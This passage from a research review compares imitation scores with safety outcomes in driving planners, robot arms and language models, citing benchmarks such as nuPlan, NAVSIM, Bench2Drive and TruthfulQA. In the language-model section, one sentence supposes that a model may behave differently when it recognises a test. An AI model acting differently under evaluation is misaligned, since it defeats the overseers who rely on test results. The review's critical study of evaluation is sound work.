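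The dataset largely explains this. Driving straight makes up 73.9% of nuScenes, and in those scenes a car's current speed and direction predict its path over the next three seconds well. When Li and colleagues replaced VAD's camera images with blank ones, it could no longer detect anything, but its planned paths hardly got worse. Every score in the table comes from an open-loop test, in which the planner doesn't control the car. The experiment therefore shows that a planner can score nearly as well on this test without camera images, but it doesn't measure how often that planner would crash.

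Open-loop tests on harder scenes can also show the difference between planners with and without cameras. *NAVSIM* removed scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and heading. That method scored 79% on the full data but 22% on the remaining scenes. On those scenes, a network given only the car's own motion and the navigation goal scored 66%, while planners with cameras scored about 84%.

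Closed-loop testing also helps distinguish planners that use cameras from those that don't, but not in every simulator. *Driving on Memory* (2026) reports that the gap between a camera-based planner and two planners without cameras grew substantially in one closed-loop simulator, where the car's recorded motion is available only for the first step. In another, which has little interaction between road users, a planner without cameras scored 32.2% and the camera-based one scored 36.4%.

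### Opposite rankings on nuPlan

A stronger conflict appeared on nuPlan, a dataset of 1,300 hours of driving with its own simulator. Its open-loop score, from 0 to 100, is high when a planner's path stays close to the human's in position and heading over eight seconds. Its closed-loop score comes from 15-second simulated drives and is higher when the planner avoids at-fault collisions, stays on the road, makes progress, gives a comfortable ride and keeps to the speed limit. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared learned planners with planners built from hand-written rules. The closed-loop scores below come from simulations in which other traffic reacts to the car.

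| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 44 | 92 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 76 | 44 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 82 | 54 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules, then learned | 84 | 92 |

Without the hybrid, the rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.75, meaning that planners that predicted the human's path better tended to drive worse. IDM, a rule more than twenty years old that follows the lane centre and keeps a gap to the car in front, beat every learned planner in closed loop.

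PDM-Closed extends IDM by producing 15 candidate paths at different speeds and sideways offsets, simulating each for four seconds and choosing the one with the best score. Its benchmark score of 92 should be discounted somewhat because the function it uses to choose closely resembles the benchmark's own metrics, an advantage IDM doesn't have.

The hybrid planner gives the cleanest evidence, because it drives exactly as PDM-Closed does but gets a different fidelity score. It keeps the first two seconds of PDM-Closed's plan, which is all the simulator's controller uses before the next plan arrives, and lets a learned network adjust the rest towards what a human would do. This raises the open-loop score from 44 to 84, because an eight-second displacement error mostly measures a part of the plan that the car never carries out. When Dauner and colleagues let the network adjust the whole plan,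 the open-loop score rose a little further, to 87, and the closed-loop score fell to 58.

In a smaller experiment in the same study, giving the car's recent motion to a learned planner that had no lane centre to follow raised its open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered its closed-loop score from 51 to 38. This is consistent with the false-cue problem described earlier.

nuPlan's traffic is imperfect in both of its modes. Replayed cars ignore the planner's car and so behave too aggressively, while reactive cars stick to the lane centre and are too passive. Even the recorded human path, replayed exactly, scored 94 among replayed cars and only 80 among reactive ones. A recording cannot respond to traffic that now moves differently, so the 80 is no measure of how well the person drove.

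### The NAVSIM score

The nuPlan result left developers with a practical problem. Displacement error was misleading, but closed-loop simulation was slow and could not yet produce realistic camera images. NAVSIM's answer was to keep the single recorded scene and score the consequences of the plan. For each scene, the score is

$$\mathrm{PDMS} = \mathrm{NC} \times \mathrm{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\mathrm{EP} + 5\,\mathrm{TTC} + 2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}$$

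NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. TTC is 0 if, at any moment, the car would soon hit something if it kept its current speed and heading. C is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within comfortable limits. EP is the car's progress along the route as a share of what the rule-based PDM-Closed planner could safely achieve.

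A car that stands still on a clear road scores 7/12, or 0.58, the same as a car that makes full progress but comes too close to another vehicle. The recorded human path is perfect on NC, DAC and TTC, and nearly all of the five points it loses are on EP, where it averages 87.5%. A planner can therefore approach or pass the human score by getting further along the road in four seconds, which is little evidence of whether it is safer than a person.

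The extended version, EPDMS, adds driving direction and traffic lights to the multiplied terms, and lane keeping and a second comfort check to the average. It also ignores any violation that the human driver committed in the same scene. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues introduced this filter in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) so that a planner would not lose points for, say, briefly using the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. The filter also makes the human demonstration a standard again, because the planner loses no points for a violation the human also committed, even an unsafe one.

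Their version of the benchmark also has a second stage, in which the planner must plan again from artificial camera views around the place the human reached after four seconds. The views nearest to where its first plan ended count most. This tests some recovery from mistakes, but the views exist before the test begins, so none of them result from the planner's own driving.

PDMS and EPDMS both correlate with nuPlan's closed-loop score much better than distance measures do. *NAVSIM* compared 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners, and PDMS had a higher correlation than the distance measure within each of five planner types. Among 83 planners, Cao and colleagues found almost no correlation between displacement error and the closed-loop score, but a correlation of 0.83 for a reduced EPDMS with one stage and 0.89 with two. Part of this agreement is by design, since PDMS began as a faster reimplementation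 of nuPlan's closed-loop score. The results show that when both scores define good driving the same way, scoring a short plan provides much of the information that a longer simulated drive would.

### NAVSIM against Bench2Drive

A test against a separately designed benchmark is more informative. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for systems that had been scored both in open loop and on Bench2Drive, which *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) calls the default closed-loop benchmark for planners that work directly from sensor data. Bench2Drive has 220 short routes in CARLA, each built around one difficult situation. Its main result is the Driving Score:

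$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{RC}_i \prod_{j} p_{ij}$$

RC is the percentage of route *i* that the car completes, and each infraction multiplies it by a penalty *p*. The penalty is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. The first of the benchmark's two protocols also applies a penalty of 0.70 each time the car drives too slowly. Under this protocol, a car that finishes a route after hitting a pedestrian scores 50, and one that finishes it with two penalties for slow driving and no other infractions scores 49. The second protocol reports speed separately and relaxes the time limit. One system, Hydra-NeXt, scores 65.89 under the first protocol and 73.86 under the second.

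For displacement error, Wang and colleagues had seven systems, all scored with the slow-driving penalty.

| System | Displacement error (m) | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 | 37.72 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 | 52.80 |
| VAD | 0.91 | 39.42 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 | 65.89 |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 | 39.88 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 42.91 |
| TCP | 1.70 | 23.63 |

If small errors predicted good driving, the rank correlation would be close to −1. Wang and colleagues report −0.36, but recomputing it from these numbers gives about −0.14. The correlation is negative only because of TCP, which is worst on both scores. Without TCP it is +0.37, so larger errors went with somewhat better driving among the other six systems. With seven systems, a rank correlation must be about 0.79 in size to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance. These data don't show that displacement error predicts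 driving performance, but they are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

PDMS matched the Driving Score far better. Across eight systems, the rank correlation between the two was 0.90, and only 3 of the 28 pairs were in the wrong order. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because most of these eight systems are different and their Driving Scores follow the other protocol. Three systems appear in both sets, and the Driving Score, PDMS and displacement error all rise from UniAD to Hydra-MDP to Hydra-NeXt.

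The individual parts of PDMS differ in how well they predict the Driving Score. The rank correlation is 0.83 for progress, 0.71 for staying on the drivable area, 0.59 for time to collision, and only 0.45 for the collision term. The last figure isn't enough to conclude that avoiding collisions in an open-loop test poorly predicts safety in closed loop, because all eight systems score within a narrow range on the collision term, from 97.8 to 99.5. The correlation also depends heavily on one system, SafeDrive, which has the best collision term but only the fifth-best Driving Score. Without SafeDrive, the correlation is 0.67.

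The Driving Score also measures progress as well as safety. It multiplies its other terms by the share of the route completed, so a car that stops permanently loses points even if it hits nothing. Where the slow-driving penalty applies, cautious driving lowers the score directly. The collision term and the Driving Score can therefore differ because of lost progress as well as crashes.

Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's drop to its cautious driving, since Bench2Drive penalizes slowness and running out of time. Their own tables make this doubtful. SafeDrive's progress score in NAVSIM is 84.3, higher than those of Hydra-NeXt (81.8) and VADv2 (82.3), the two systems with lower PDMS that overtake it on Bench2Drive. The Driving Scores in this comparison also come from the protocol that leaves out the penalty for slow driving. SafeDrive may still hesitate in traffic that reacts to it, which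 a four-second plan would not reveal, but only a breakdown of its infractions could show whether caution explains the drop.

Using published results also weakens the comparison. The systems differ in cameras, network size and training data, and some may have been tested in slightly different versions on the two benchmarks. Repeated runs of one system on Bench2Drive can differ by about 5 points, which is more than the gap between some systems ranked next to each other.

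### Agreement within one model family

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Waymo researchers Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that both kinds of score improved together when they varied only the scale of a single design. They trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters on 447,000 hours of driving. As the computing budget grew, validation loss fell along a smooth curve, and displacement error fell too. They then had models from the series drive a given route in 30-second simulations with both replayed and simulated traffic. The number of failed scenarios fell along a similar curve.

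A scenario counts as a failure if the policy causes a collision, or if it travels significantly further or less far than the human driver did. A policy that drove the whole scenario safely but much more slowly than the person would therefore fail. Because the failure count is partly a closed-loop measure of fidelity, some agreement with validation loss is to be expected. The total also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fewer collisions.

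Baniodeh and colleagues also tuned every policy to be about equally assertive, so that scenarios with too much and too little progress occurred in a similar ratio. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of scale, but it removes one of the ways real systems differ.

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, a smaller study that does report collisions, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a behaviour-cloning policy on increasing amounts of recorded traffic. With more data, the policy's realism score improved and it collided and left the road less often, though most of the gain came by about 20,000 scenes. Policies trained by trial and error in simulation followed a similar trend, with far fewer collisions overall.

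The improvement had limits that the totals did not show. Jeon and colleagues read predictions out of the networks' internal activity and found that the policies often registered the critical vehicle too late in near-collisions. They also drove worse when other vehicles were removed at random, though an emptier road should be easier.

Scale improved both kinds of score because more data and larger networks help a policy both to predict what a human would do and to avoid mistakes. The scores agreed less in comparisons across systems because systems also differ in design, inputs and training objectives, which can improve one score at the expense of the other. Adding the car's recent motion as an input did this on nuPlan. Baniodeh and colleagues offer a similar account of why earlier comparisons found so little agreement.

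The 2018 experiments fit this too. The 45 models were closely related, yet the overall correlation between the two scores was weak because Codevilla and colleagues varied the kind of data, the loss and the regularisation as well as the amount of training data. When only the amount of data changed, the two scores mostly moved together. In the new town, the model with the lowest squared error completed the most trips, and the one with the highest error completed none. So a developer scaling up one design can learn more from validation loss than a regulator comparing designs from several companies.

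### Planning a turn and driving one

By 2026, several planners scored within a few points of the human path on NAVSIM. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested whether such planners could make an ordinary right-angle turn. The test used 269 turns from three simulators, AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM, which rebuild scenes from real recordings and draw new camera images as the car moves. A turn fails if the car causes a collision, leaves the road, misses the turn, stalls or never reaches the junction. Running a red light or crossing a lane marking doesn't count as a failure.

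The table lists the four released planners for which an extended NAVSIM score could be reported, with the share of turns they passed in each simulator.

| Planner | EPDMS | AlpaSim (%) | Odyssey (%) | HUGSIM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garage | 88.6 | 54.2 | 40.6 | 51.3 |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 41.9 |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13.2 | 37.8 | 54.3 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 8.9 | 33.3 | 68.1 |
| Recorded human drive | 94.5 | 100 | 89.4 | 88.0 |

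These four planners produced an acceptable plan in 86 to 95% of NAVSIM's own turning scenes, under a stricter rule that also covers red lights. In closed loop they passed 9 to 68% of turns. Most of the difficulty was specific to turning, since garage, DrivoR and WA-JEPA passed about nine in ten equally long stretches of straight road on Odyssey.

This gap comes from testing planners only at or near places that a human driver reached, not from rewarding imitation, since NAVSIM already scores outcomes. In about half of NAVSIM's turning scenes, the car is already mid-turn and the planner only needs to continue. At the start of a turn, four seconds is often too short for a wrong plan to leave the road. In one scene, the human turned 50 degrees to the right, but a planner that went almost straight still scored 0.95.

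Rankings also differ between simulators. AlpaSim exactly reverses the EPDMS ranking of the four planners, while HUGSIM nearly preserves it. Developers had worked with AlpaSim for garage and with HUGSIM for DrivoR and WA-JEPA, and each of these planners did best on the simulator its developers had used. Results also depend on the controller, the program that converts a plan into steering. When Gao and colleagues replaced Odyssey's controller with one like AlpaSim's, a policy they had trained themselves passed only half as many turns. Guan and colleagues list controllers and simulator dynamics among the reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results differ, and neither has anything to do with how well a policy copies people. The human row is also a replay, and its failures on HUGSIM are collisions with inserted traffic that the recording could not avoid.

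Most failed turns involved no other vehicle. Among the six released planners in the full study, at-fault collisions with vehicles accounted for about 10% of failed turns, while leaving the road accounted for 38 to 48%. Some of the remaining failures, such as stalling or driving past the turn, were not necessarily dangerous.

To find the cause, Gao and colleagues started the car from eight slightly different positions before each HUGSIM turn. Most planners passed from some positions and failed from others on 23 to 41% of turns. The passing and failing drives looked alike on the approach to the junction, but inside it the failing car's heading drifted away from the human driver's.

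The researchers then repeated turns that each planner normally passed, but rotated the car on the spot by 4 degrees as it entered the junction. When the car pointed towards the inside of the turn, Garage failed 3 of 17 turns and the researchers' own policy failed 5 of 27. WA-JEPA failed 14 of 44 when the car pointed towards the outside. Rotating the car the other way caused no failures for any of the three. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm instead caused 1 failure in 176 runs.

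On turns that planners normally failed, the researchers corrected the plan instead. Before each plan reached the controller, they rotated it by the difference between the car's heading and the human's, typically less than 2 degrees. They then repeated the test with the direction of rotation chosen at random, to check whether any small rotation would work as well.

| Failed turns | Rescued by the correction | Rescued by a random direction |
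|---|---|---|
| garage, AlpaSim | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Their own policy, AlpaSim | 9 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Three planners, Odyssey | 20 of 42 | 1 of 42 |

The correction needs the human's path, so no car could use it on a new road. It is still the most direct diagnostic evidence in this group of studies, because it changes one thing and leaves the planner unchanged. It also shows that safe driving can require staying close to the human's path. These planners matched people well from the human's own positions but corrected too little from positions they had reached themselves, where errors compound. In junctions, garage's plan strayed more than a metre from the human path on 2 to 3% of frames when it started from recorded positions, and on 12% when it started from its own. The experiments cover only a few planners, though, and the harmful direction differed between them, so they don't establish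 a common mechanism.

The policy that Gao and colleagues trained themselves scored lower than all four planners in the table on NAVSIM's turning scenes, where its plans succeeded in 84% of cases, but it passed more turns than any of them on both AlpaSim and Odyssey. It had trained in AlpaSim but not in Odyssey. Gao and colleagues started with an open-source lane-keeping model that had not been designed for junctions, and retrained 5% of its parameters. It passed 19% of AlpaSim's turns at first, 51% after training on recorded human driving, and 76% after DAgger, which added situations from the policy's own drives. Trained without those situations, it scored 9 to 15 percentage points lower in each of the three simulators.

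## Robot arms: prediction error against success on the bench

Unlike a car, a small robot arm can fail hundreds of times in the real world with little damage or expense, so studies of robot arms can compare imitation scores with results from physical trials. But most of these studies count completed tasks, and only a few measure harm.

In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues trained policies for simulated robot arms, saved copies called checkpoints at regular intervals, and ran each checkpoint 50 times. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, or simply the last one, gave a success rate 10 to 100% lower than that of the best checkpoint. Some of this gap is luck, because the best of 30 or 40 checkpoints will look better over 50 runs than it really is, but luck explains little of the largest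 drops.

### Four policies and one task

Cowling made a similar comparison on a physical arm, using the ball-and-basket task described earlier. Cowling kept 25 demonstrations out of training and arranged the other 200 into sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200, each containing the smaller ones. Cowling then trained four types of policy on every set. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task from these demonstrations alone. SmolVLA and π0.5 had already been trained on data from many other robots, and also received the task as a written instruction. Each policy predicts a sequence of actions, carries out some or all of them, and then takes a new observation.

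Every trial began with the arm at rest and the balls in one of ten fixed arrangements. A trial succeeded if the green ball was in the basket within 30 seconds. The analysis covers 82 checkpoints and 930 trials, and its main fidelity measure is action error on the 25 held-out demonstrations.

Within each type of policy, checkpoints with lower error tended to succeed more often, which the table shows as a negative rank correlation. Diffusion Policy appears twice because Cowling also trained it on a copy of the demonstrations with the pause at the start of each one removed.

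| Policy | Error against success | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Among checkpoints with the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, original | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

To produce the middle column of correlations, Cowling simulated the trials 5,000 times, assuming that a checkpoint's chance of success depended only on how many demonstrations it had been trained on. The simulated correlations nearly match the observed ones, so the number of demonstrations alone could have predicted success about as well as prediction error did.

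The last column compares checkpoints that differ only in the randomness of training, and none of its correlations is distinguishable from zero. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most checkpoints had only ten trials. That leaves a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way, so there may have been few real differences to predict. The exception is SmolVLA, whose four checkpoints trained on 200 demonstrations moved the arm in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten trials, while their errors differed by only about 1%.

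### A reversed ranking

Comparing the types with each other reverses the relationship. At 200 demonstrations, the correlation between error and success across the five rows was +0.90, so policies with larger errors tended to succeed more often. The original Diffusion Policy had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of its 110 trials. The counts below come from a companion paper, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026).

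| Policy | Future steps scored | Successes at 200 demonstrations | Arm never started, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 100 | 35 of 40 | 0 of 300 |
| π0.5 | 50 | 29 of 40 | 0 of 200 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | 24 | 12 of 30 | 15 of 150 |
| SmolVLA | 50 | 15 of 40 | 94 of 200 |
| Diffusion Policy, original | 24 | 2 of 20 | 106 of 110 |

A correlation of +0.90 across five entries could be chance, since 5 of the 120 possible orderings would give a value at least that high. The different prediction horizons are a bigger problem, because they favour policies scored over fewer steps. The number of steps scored has a rank correlation of +0.74 with success in this table, so the horizons alone could produce much of the reversal.

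Only SmolVLA and π0.5 have the same horizon. At 200 demonstrations, their errors were 4.98 and 5.11, and their success rates were 38% and 73%. The errors differ by less than 3%, so the pair mainly shows that models with similar action error can have very different success rates, though Cowling takes it as a sign that the reversal holds in a fair comparison.

### Arms that never start

Action error did not show whether the arm would move at all. The original Diffusion Policy left the arm at rest in 96% of its trials, and SmolVLA did so in 47%. Held-out demonstrations cannot contain this failure because the person demonstrating always moved eventually.

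Testing prediction error on these recordings even favors a policy that fails to start moving. Each recording begins with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds long, before the operator moves, and during that pause the correct prediction is to hold still. Every frame after the pause shows the arm already moving, so the test doesn't measure what the policy would do if it were still waiting. The policy described earlier that repeats a driver's last action, and so never starts to brake, has much the same flaw.

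How far ahead each policy predicts may partly explain which ones froze. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA predict about 1.6 seconds ahead, which is shorter than the usual pause, so at the start of most demonstrations their entire training target is to stay still. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds ahead, which usually includes the first movement. Some other factor must also matter, because π0.5 predicts no further ahead than SmolVLA and never froze.

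Trimming the pause gave the clearest evidence about the cause. Across four matched pairs of training set and random seed, Diffusion Policy went from 2 successes in 40 trials to 34 in 70. Its error on held-out demonstrations rose slightly, but the two errors are not directly comparable because trimming also changed the test frames. Cowling also retrained a policy on the untrimmed data and tested it alongside the policies trained on trimmed data. It failed to start in 9 of 10 trials, so a change in the equipment is unlikely to explain the improvement.

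The pause does not always cause freezing, though. Two other policies retrained on untrimmed data started in 12 of 20 trials. Lighting also mattered, because the room was dimmer during the trials than during the demonstrations. Five checkpoints of the original Diffusion Policy started in 16 of 50 trials in brighter light and 2 of 50 in dim light.

The same data also provide the best argument for action error, which may be a fair guide to how well a policy handles the ball once the arm is moving. For SmolVLA, error correlated at only −0.18 with how often the arm started, but at −0.81 with success in the trials where it did start. At 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA succeeded in 71% of the trials it started and π0.5 in 73%, consistent with their nearly equal errors. However, the amount of data could also explain much of the −0.81 correlation, since SmolVLA's success rate in started trials rose from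 11% with 12 demonstrations to 71% with 200.

These results come from one task on one inexpensive arm, in a study by a single author at the Danish company fysical.ai. The operator who scored the trials knew which policy was running. A later check against the recordings changed 27 of 1,340 scores, too few to affect the main findings.

The study also measured task success rather than safety, which might have given quite different results. The original Diffusion Policy never moved in 106 of its 110 trials and succeeded in 3, so at most one trial can have ended in a collision. It rarely completed the task but did almost no harm, much like the "vacuous-safe" runs in *MANIGUARD*. Across all 1,340 trials in the companion paper, Cowling recorded 127 collisions. In 79, the arm knocked the ball out of play, and in the other 48 it hit the basket, the table or a camera. Cowling counted these as failed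 trials and did not report how hard the arm hit.

### Better measures of error

Validation loss was a worse guide than action error for the policies that work by removing noise. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, Cowling found that validation loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint, a tenth of the way through training. It then rose two- to fivefold, while action error stayed roughly level or fell by as much as 29%.

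The two measures diverge because a network that has memorised its demonstrations pulls noisy input towards the actions in them. For an unseen frame, this pull is wrong at many stages of noise removal, which raises the loss, but the complete process can still end at a suitable action. A developer who stopped training at the lowest loss would have kept a policy with an action error up to 41% higher than the final policy's. Cowling tested only final checkpoints on the arm, so it is unknown whether the earlier ones would have succeeded less often.

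Another remedy is to measure error only in the decisive parts of a task, such as grasping or inserting an object. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent mark these parts in each held-out demonstration. They then computed the error there, after averaging overlapping predictions as the robot would and allowing for small differences in timing. Across 27 simulated checkpoints, this strengthened the rank correlation between error and success from −0.61 to −0.87. Restricting the ordinary error to the decisive parts, with no other change, gave −0.78. This supports the earlier argument that averages hide brief but important moments.

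The improvement was greatest when the policies differed only in how much data they had learned from. In that case, ordinary error had a correlation of +0.90 with success, meaning that policies with higher error tended to succeed more, while the new measure had the expected negative correlation, at −0.70. In Cowling's study, by contrast, more data lowered the error and raised success for every type of policy. The sign of the correlation can therefore depend on the robot, the task and the training method.

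Results on a real arm were mixed. Huang and colleagues compared four policies on each of four tasks, once in unfamiliar surroundings and once with unfamiliar objects. The new measure ranked the policies perfectly in three of four comparisons on the two tasks where the same people had recorded the training and test demonstrations, but in only one of four on the two tasks where different people had recorded the test demonstrations. A policy can score worse simply because the person in the test demonstrations has a different style. For unplugging a device in new surroundings, both the old and new measures tended to rank less successful policies higher.

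Scoring decisive moments would also miss an arm that never starts, because the policy still sees only frames from human demonstrations. Cowling proposes a separate test that would show each policy the opening frames and check whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. Nobody has yet shown that the test predicts how often a real arm starts.

### Simulated trials

A simulator lets the policy act, so an arm that never starts moving will fail in simulation too. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind, used a video model as the simulator. The model takes a starting image and the robot's planned movements, then generates what the robot's four cameras would see. People scored eight-second videos of eight policies on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and the researchers ran the same combinations on a real two-armed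 robot. The video scores ranked the policies accurately, but success rates were lower in the videos than in the real trials.

Other simulators have also ranked policies well. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested five policies on the same model of arm as Cowling's and found the same order in simulation and reality, though every policy scored higher in simulation. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations on four tasks for ACT, Diffusion Policy, π0 and π0.5. That comparison included intermediate checkpoints, which Cowling never tested on the arm.

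Simulated success rates can be far from real ones. In *SimFoundry* (2026), π0 and π0.5 stacked dishes successfully in all their real trials, but in only 34% and 64% of simulated ones. A third policy succeeded in 40% of real trials and never in simulation. The ranking of policies also depends on the simulator. *PolaRiS* (2025) reports accurate rankings from its own simulator after some extra training of each policy, while *SimFoundry* found that most policies performed poorly in that simulator. A correct ranking is enough for a developer choosing between two policies, but deciding whether a robot is safe enough for a home requires an accurate success rate, because the decision depends on how often the robot will fail.

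Simulation can at least expose dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk. The Google DeepMind team edited hazards into the video model's starting images. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it shut the lid with scissors still inside. The team then set up both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. These examples don't establish how common such failures are.

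### Counting damage

Of the studies that measure harm directly, the simulated tests by Fan and colleagues cover the most policies. They found violations in 22% of successful runs and 58% of failed ones, so successful runs were safer overall. But within a single group of tasks, ranking policies by success rate did little to predict which were safest. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the policies learned to reduce errors in their actions or final positions, and neither kind of error includes contact force. In a small pilot on a real arm, the same model as Cowling's, they reviewed video of 26 successful runs and judged 4 unsafe.

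Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, went further and estimated the damage to each object. In their simulator, every object starts with a health of 100 and loses some whenever it meets too much force, heat, cold or liquid. The loss from contact at each moment is

$$d = \Lambda \max(\alpha F_{\parallel} + \beta F_{\perp} - E,\; 0)$$

where *F*<sub>∥</sub> is the force along the direction in which the object is accelerating, as in an impact, and *F*<sub>⊥</sub> is the force across it, as in squeezing. The weights α and β set how much each kind of force counts. *E* is the load the object can bear unharmed, and Λ sets how quickly it breaks beyond that. A run counts as safe only if the robot completes the task and every object's health stays above 95. In simulation, a policy trained on all the demonstrations for wiping a countertop completed every run, but only 35% of them safely.

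The researchers then tested two policies per task on a real arm, which had to put a cereal box on a shelf beside fragile objects and pour water near a laptop. One policy had learned from people who saw only the ordinary view of the simulator. The other had learned from a larger collection after the researchers removed every demonstration in which an object's health fell below 95. Each approach had 20 trials across the two tasks.

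| Demonstrations | Completed | Completed safely | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damage display | 70% | 5% | 75% |
| Damaging ones removed | 75% | 65% | 15% |

The two approaches succeeded almost equally often, but one completed 13 trials safely and the other only one. They differed both in the removal of damaging demonstrations and in who made the recordings, since the larger collection included some by people who could see each object's health as they worked. Whatever the cause, the result fits the earlier argument that closely copying a careless demonstrator does not make a policy safe.

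Balaji and colleagues found a gap between success and safety in their trials, but they did not report how closely each policy matched its demonstrations. The trials therefore do not show whether the policies that match most closely do the most damage.

Some robots deliberately depart from a demonstration, because a robot whose body differs from its human teacher's may hit something if it repeats the same movements. In *SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), a robot considers several movements close to the human's and chooses among those with the lowest predicted risk of collision, excessive force or a lost grip. If none looks safe, the robot backs up and tries another way, such as a different grasp. It can therefore finish the task safely even when its path is a poor copy of the human's.

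## Language models: matching reference answers against avoiding harm

Even one sentence from a language model can cause harm, but usually only when someone acts on it. Evaluators seldom see that happen, so they grade the text instead. The resulting outcome score reflects the grader's mistakes as well as the model's.

### How a model imitates, and how evaluators score its harm

Imitation takes place in two stages. Developers first train a base model on a vast amount of human text, much of it from the web. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and training raises the probability of the token that the writer used. The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, does the same with example answers to requests. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning*, average the following loss over all pairs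 of request and answer:

$$\ell(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid p,\, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where *p* is the request, *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>T</sub> are the tokens of the example answer, and π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model gives to each token after seeing the request and the tokens before it. This is behaviour cloning with tokens as the actions. Every token adds one term to the sum, so "not" has no more weight than "the".

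The loss for matching reference answers favours refusing a dangerous request only if the training examples include refusals. Developers of chat models therefore add such examples or train the model further on people's preferences between answers.

To check the result, evaluators measure how often harmful requests get unsafe answers. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) defines this rate as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}\mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{Judge}(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)) = \text{unsafe}\right]$$

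*H* is the set of requests, and the term for each request *x* is 1 if the judge labels the model's answer unsafe and 0 otherwise. ASR stands for attack success rate, a name researchers use even when the requests don't try to trick the model. The judge is usually another trained model. Lu and colleagues used a classifier that scored the answers to 518 toxic prompts from 0 to 5. Because safe answers did not always score exactly 0, the scores could not show which answers were safe, so they added an OpenAI moderation tool that flags harmful answers. Any such rate applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way there as it does when it recognises a test.

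### Falsehoods learned from people

People write many things that are untrue, and a model that predicts their writing well should learn to repeat them. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) called a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is likely in the model's training text. A model makes multiplication errors, by contrast, when it has learned its training text too poorly, so better imitation should make these errors rarer and imitative falsehoods more common.

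TruthfulQA contains 817 questions on 38 topics, including health and law, that some people would answer wrongly. The researchers tried their first questions on the largest version of GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false. "No comment" therefore passes, so they also scored whether each answer was informative.

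| | True (%) | True and informative (%) | False and informative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person with internet access | 94 | 87 | 6 |
| GPT-3, with its most helpful prompt | 58 | 21 | 42 |

Within each family of models, the larger ones were generally less truthful. The largest model in the open GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model in that family one-sixtieth its size. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only "You smash a mirror," while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

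The small model's answer in the mirror example is true mainly because it says so little. Larger models gave more informative answers, so they may have scored worse because they had more chances to be wrong. A multiple-choice version removes the small models' advantage by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to true and false reference answers. Larger models did worse there too, and most scored below chance.

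The filtering is also a concern, because removing questions that the largest GPT-3 could answer makes that model look worse. Lin and colleagues therefore changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these control questions, so the form of the questions was not the problem. On the original questions, larger GPT-Neo/J models did worse than smaller ones, as with GPT-3, even though they were not used in the filtering. But they had learned from similar text and could share GPT-3's other weaknesses. The link to imitation is indirect, because Lin and colleagues used model size as a proxy for fidelity, based on earlier scaling studies which found that larger models fit human text better.

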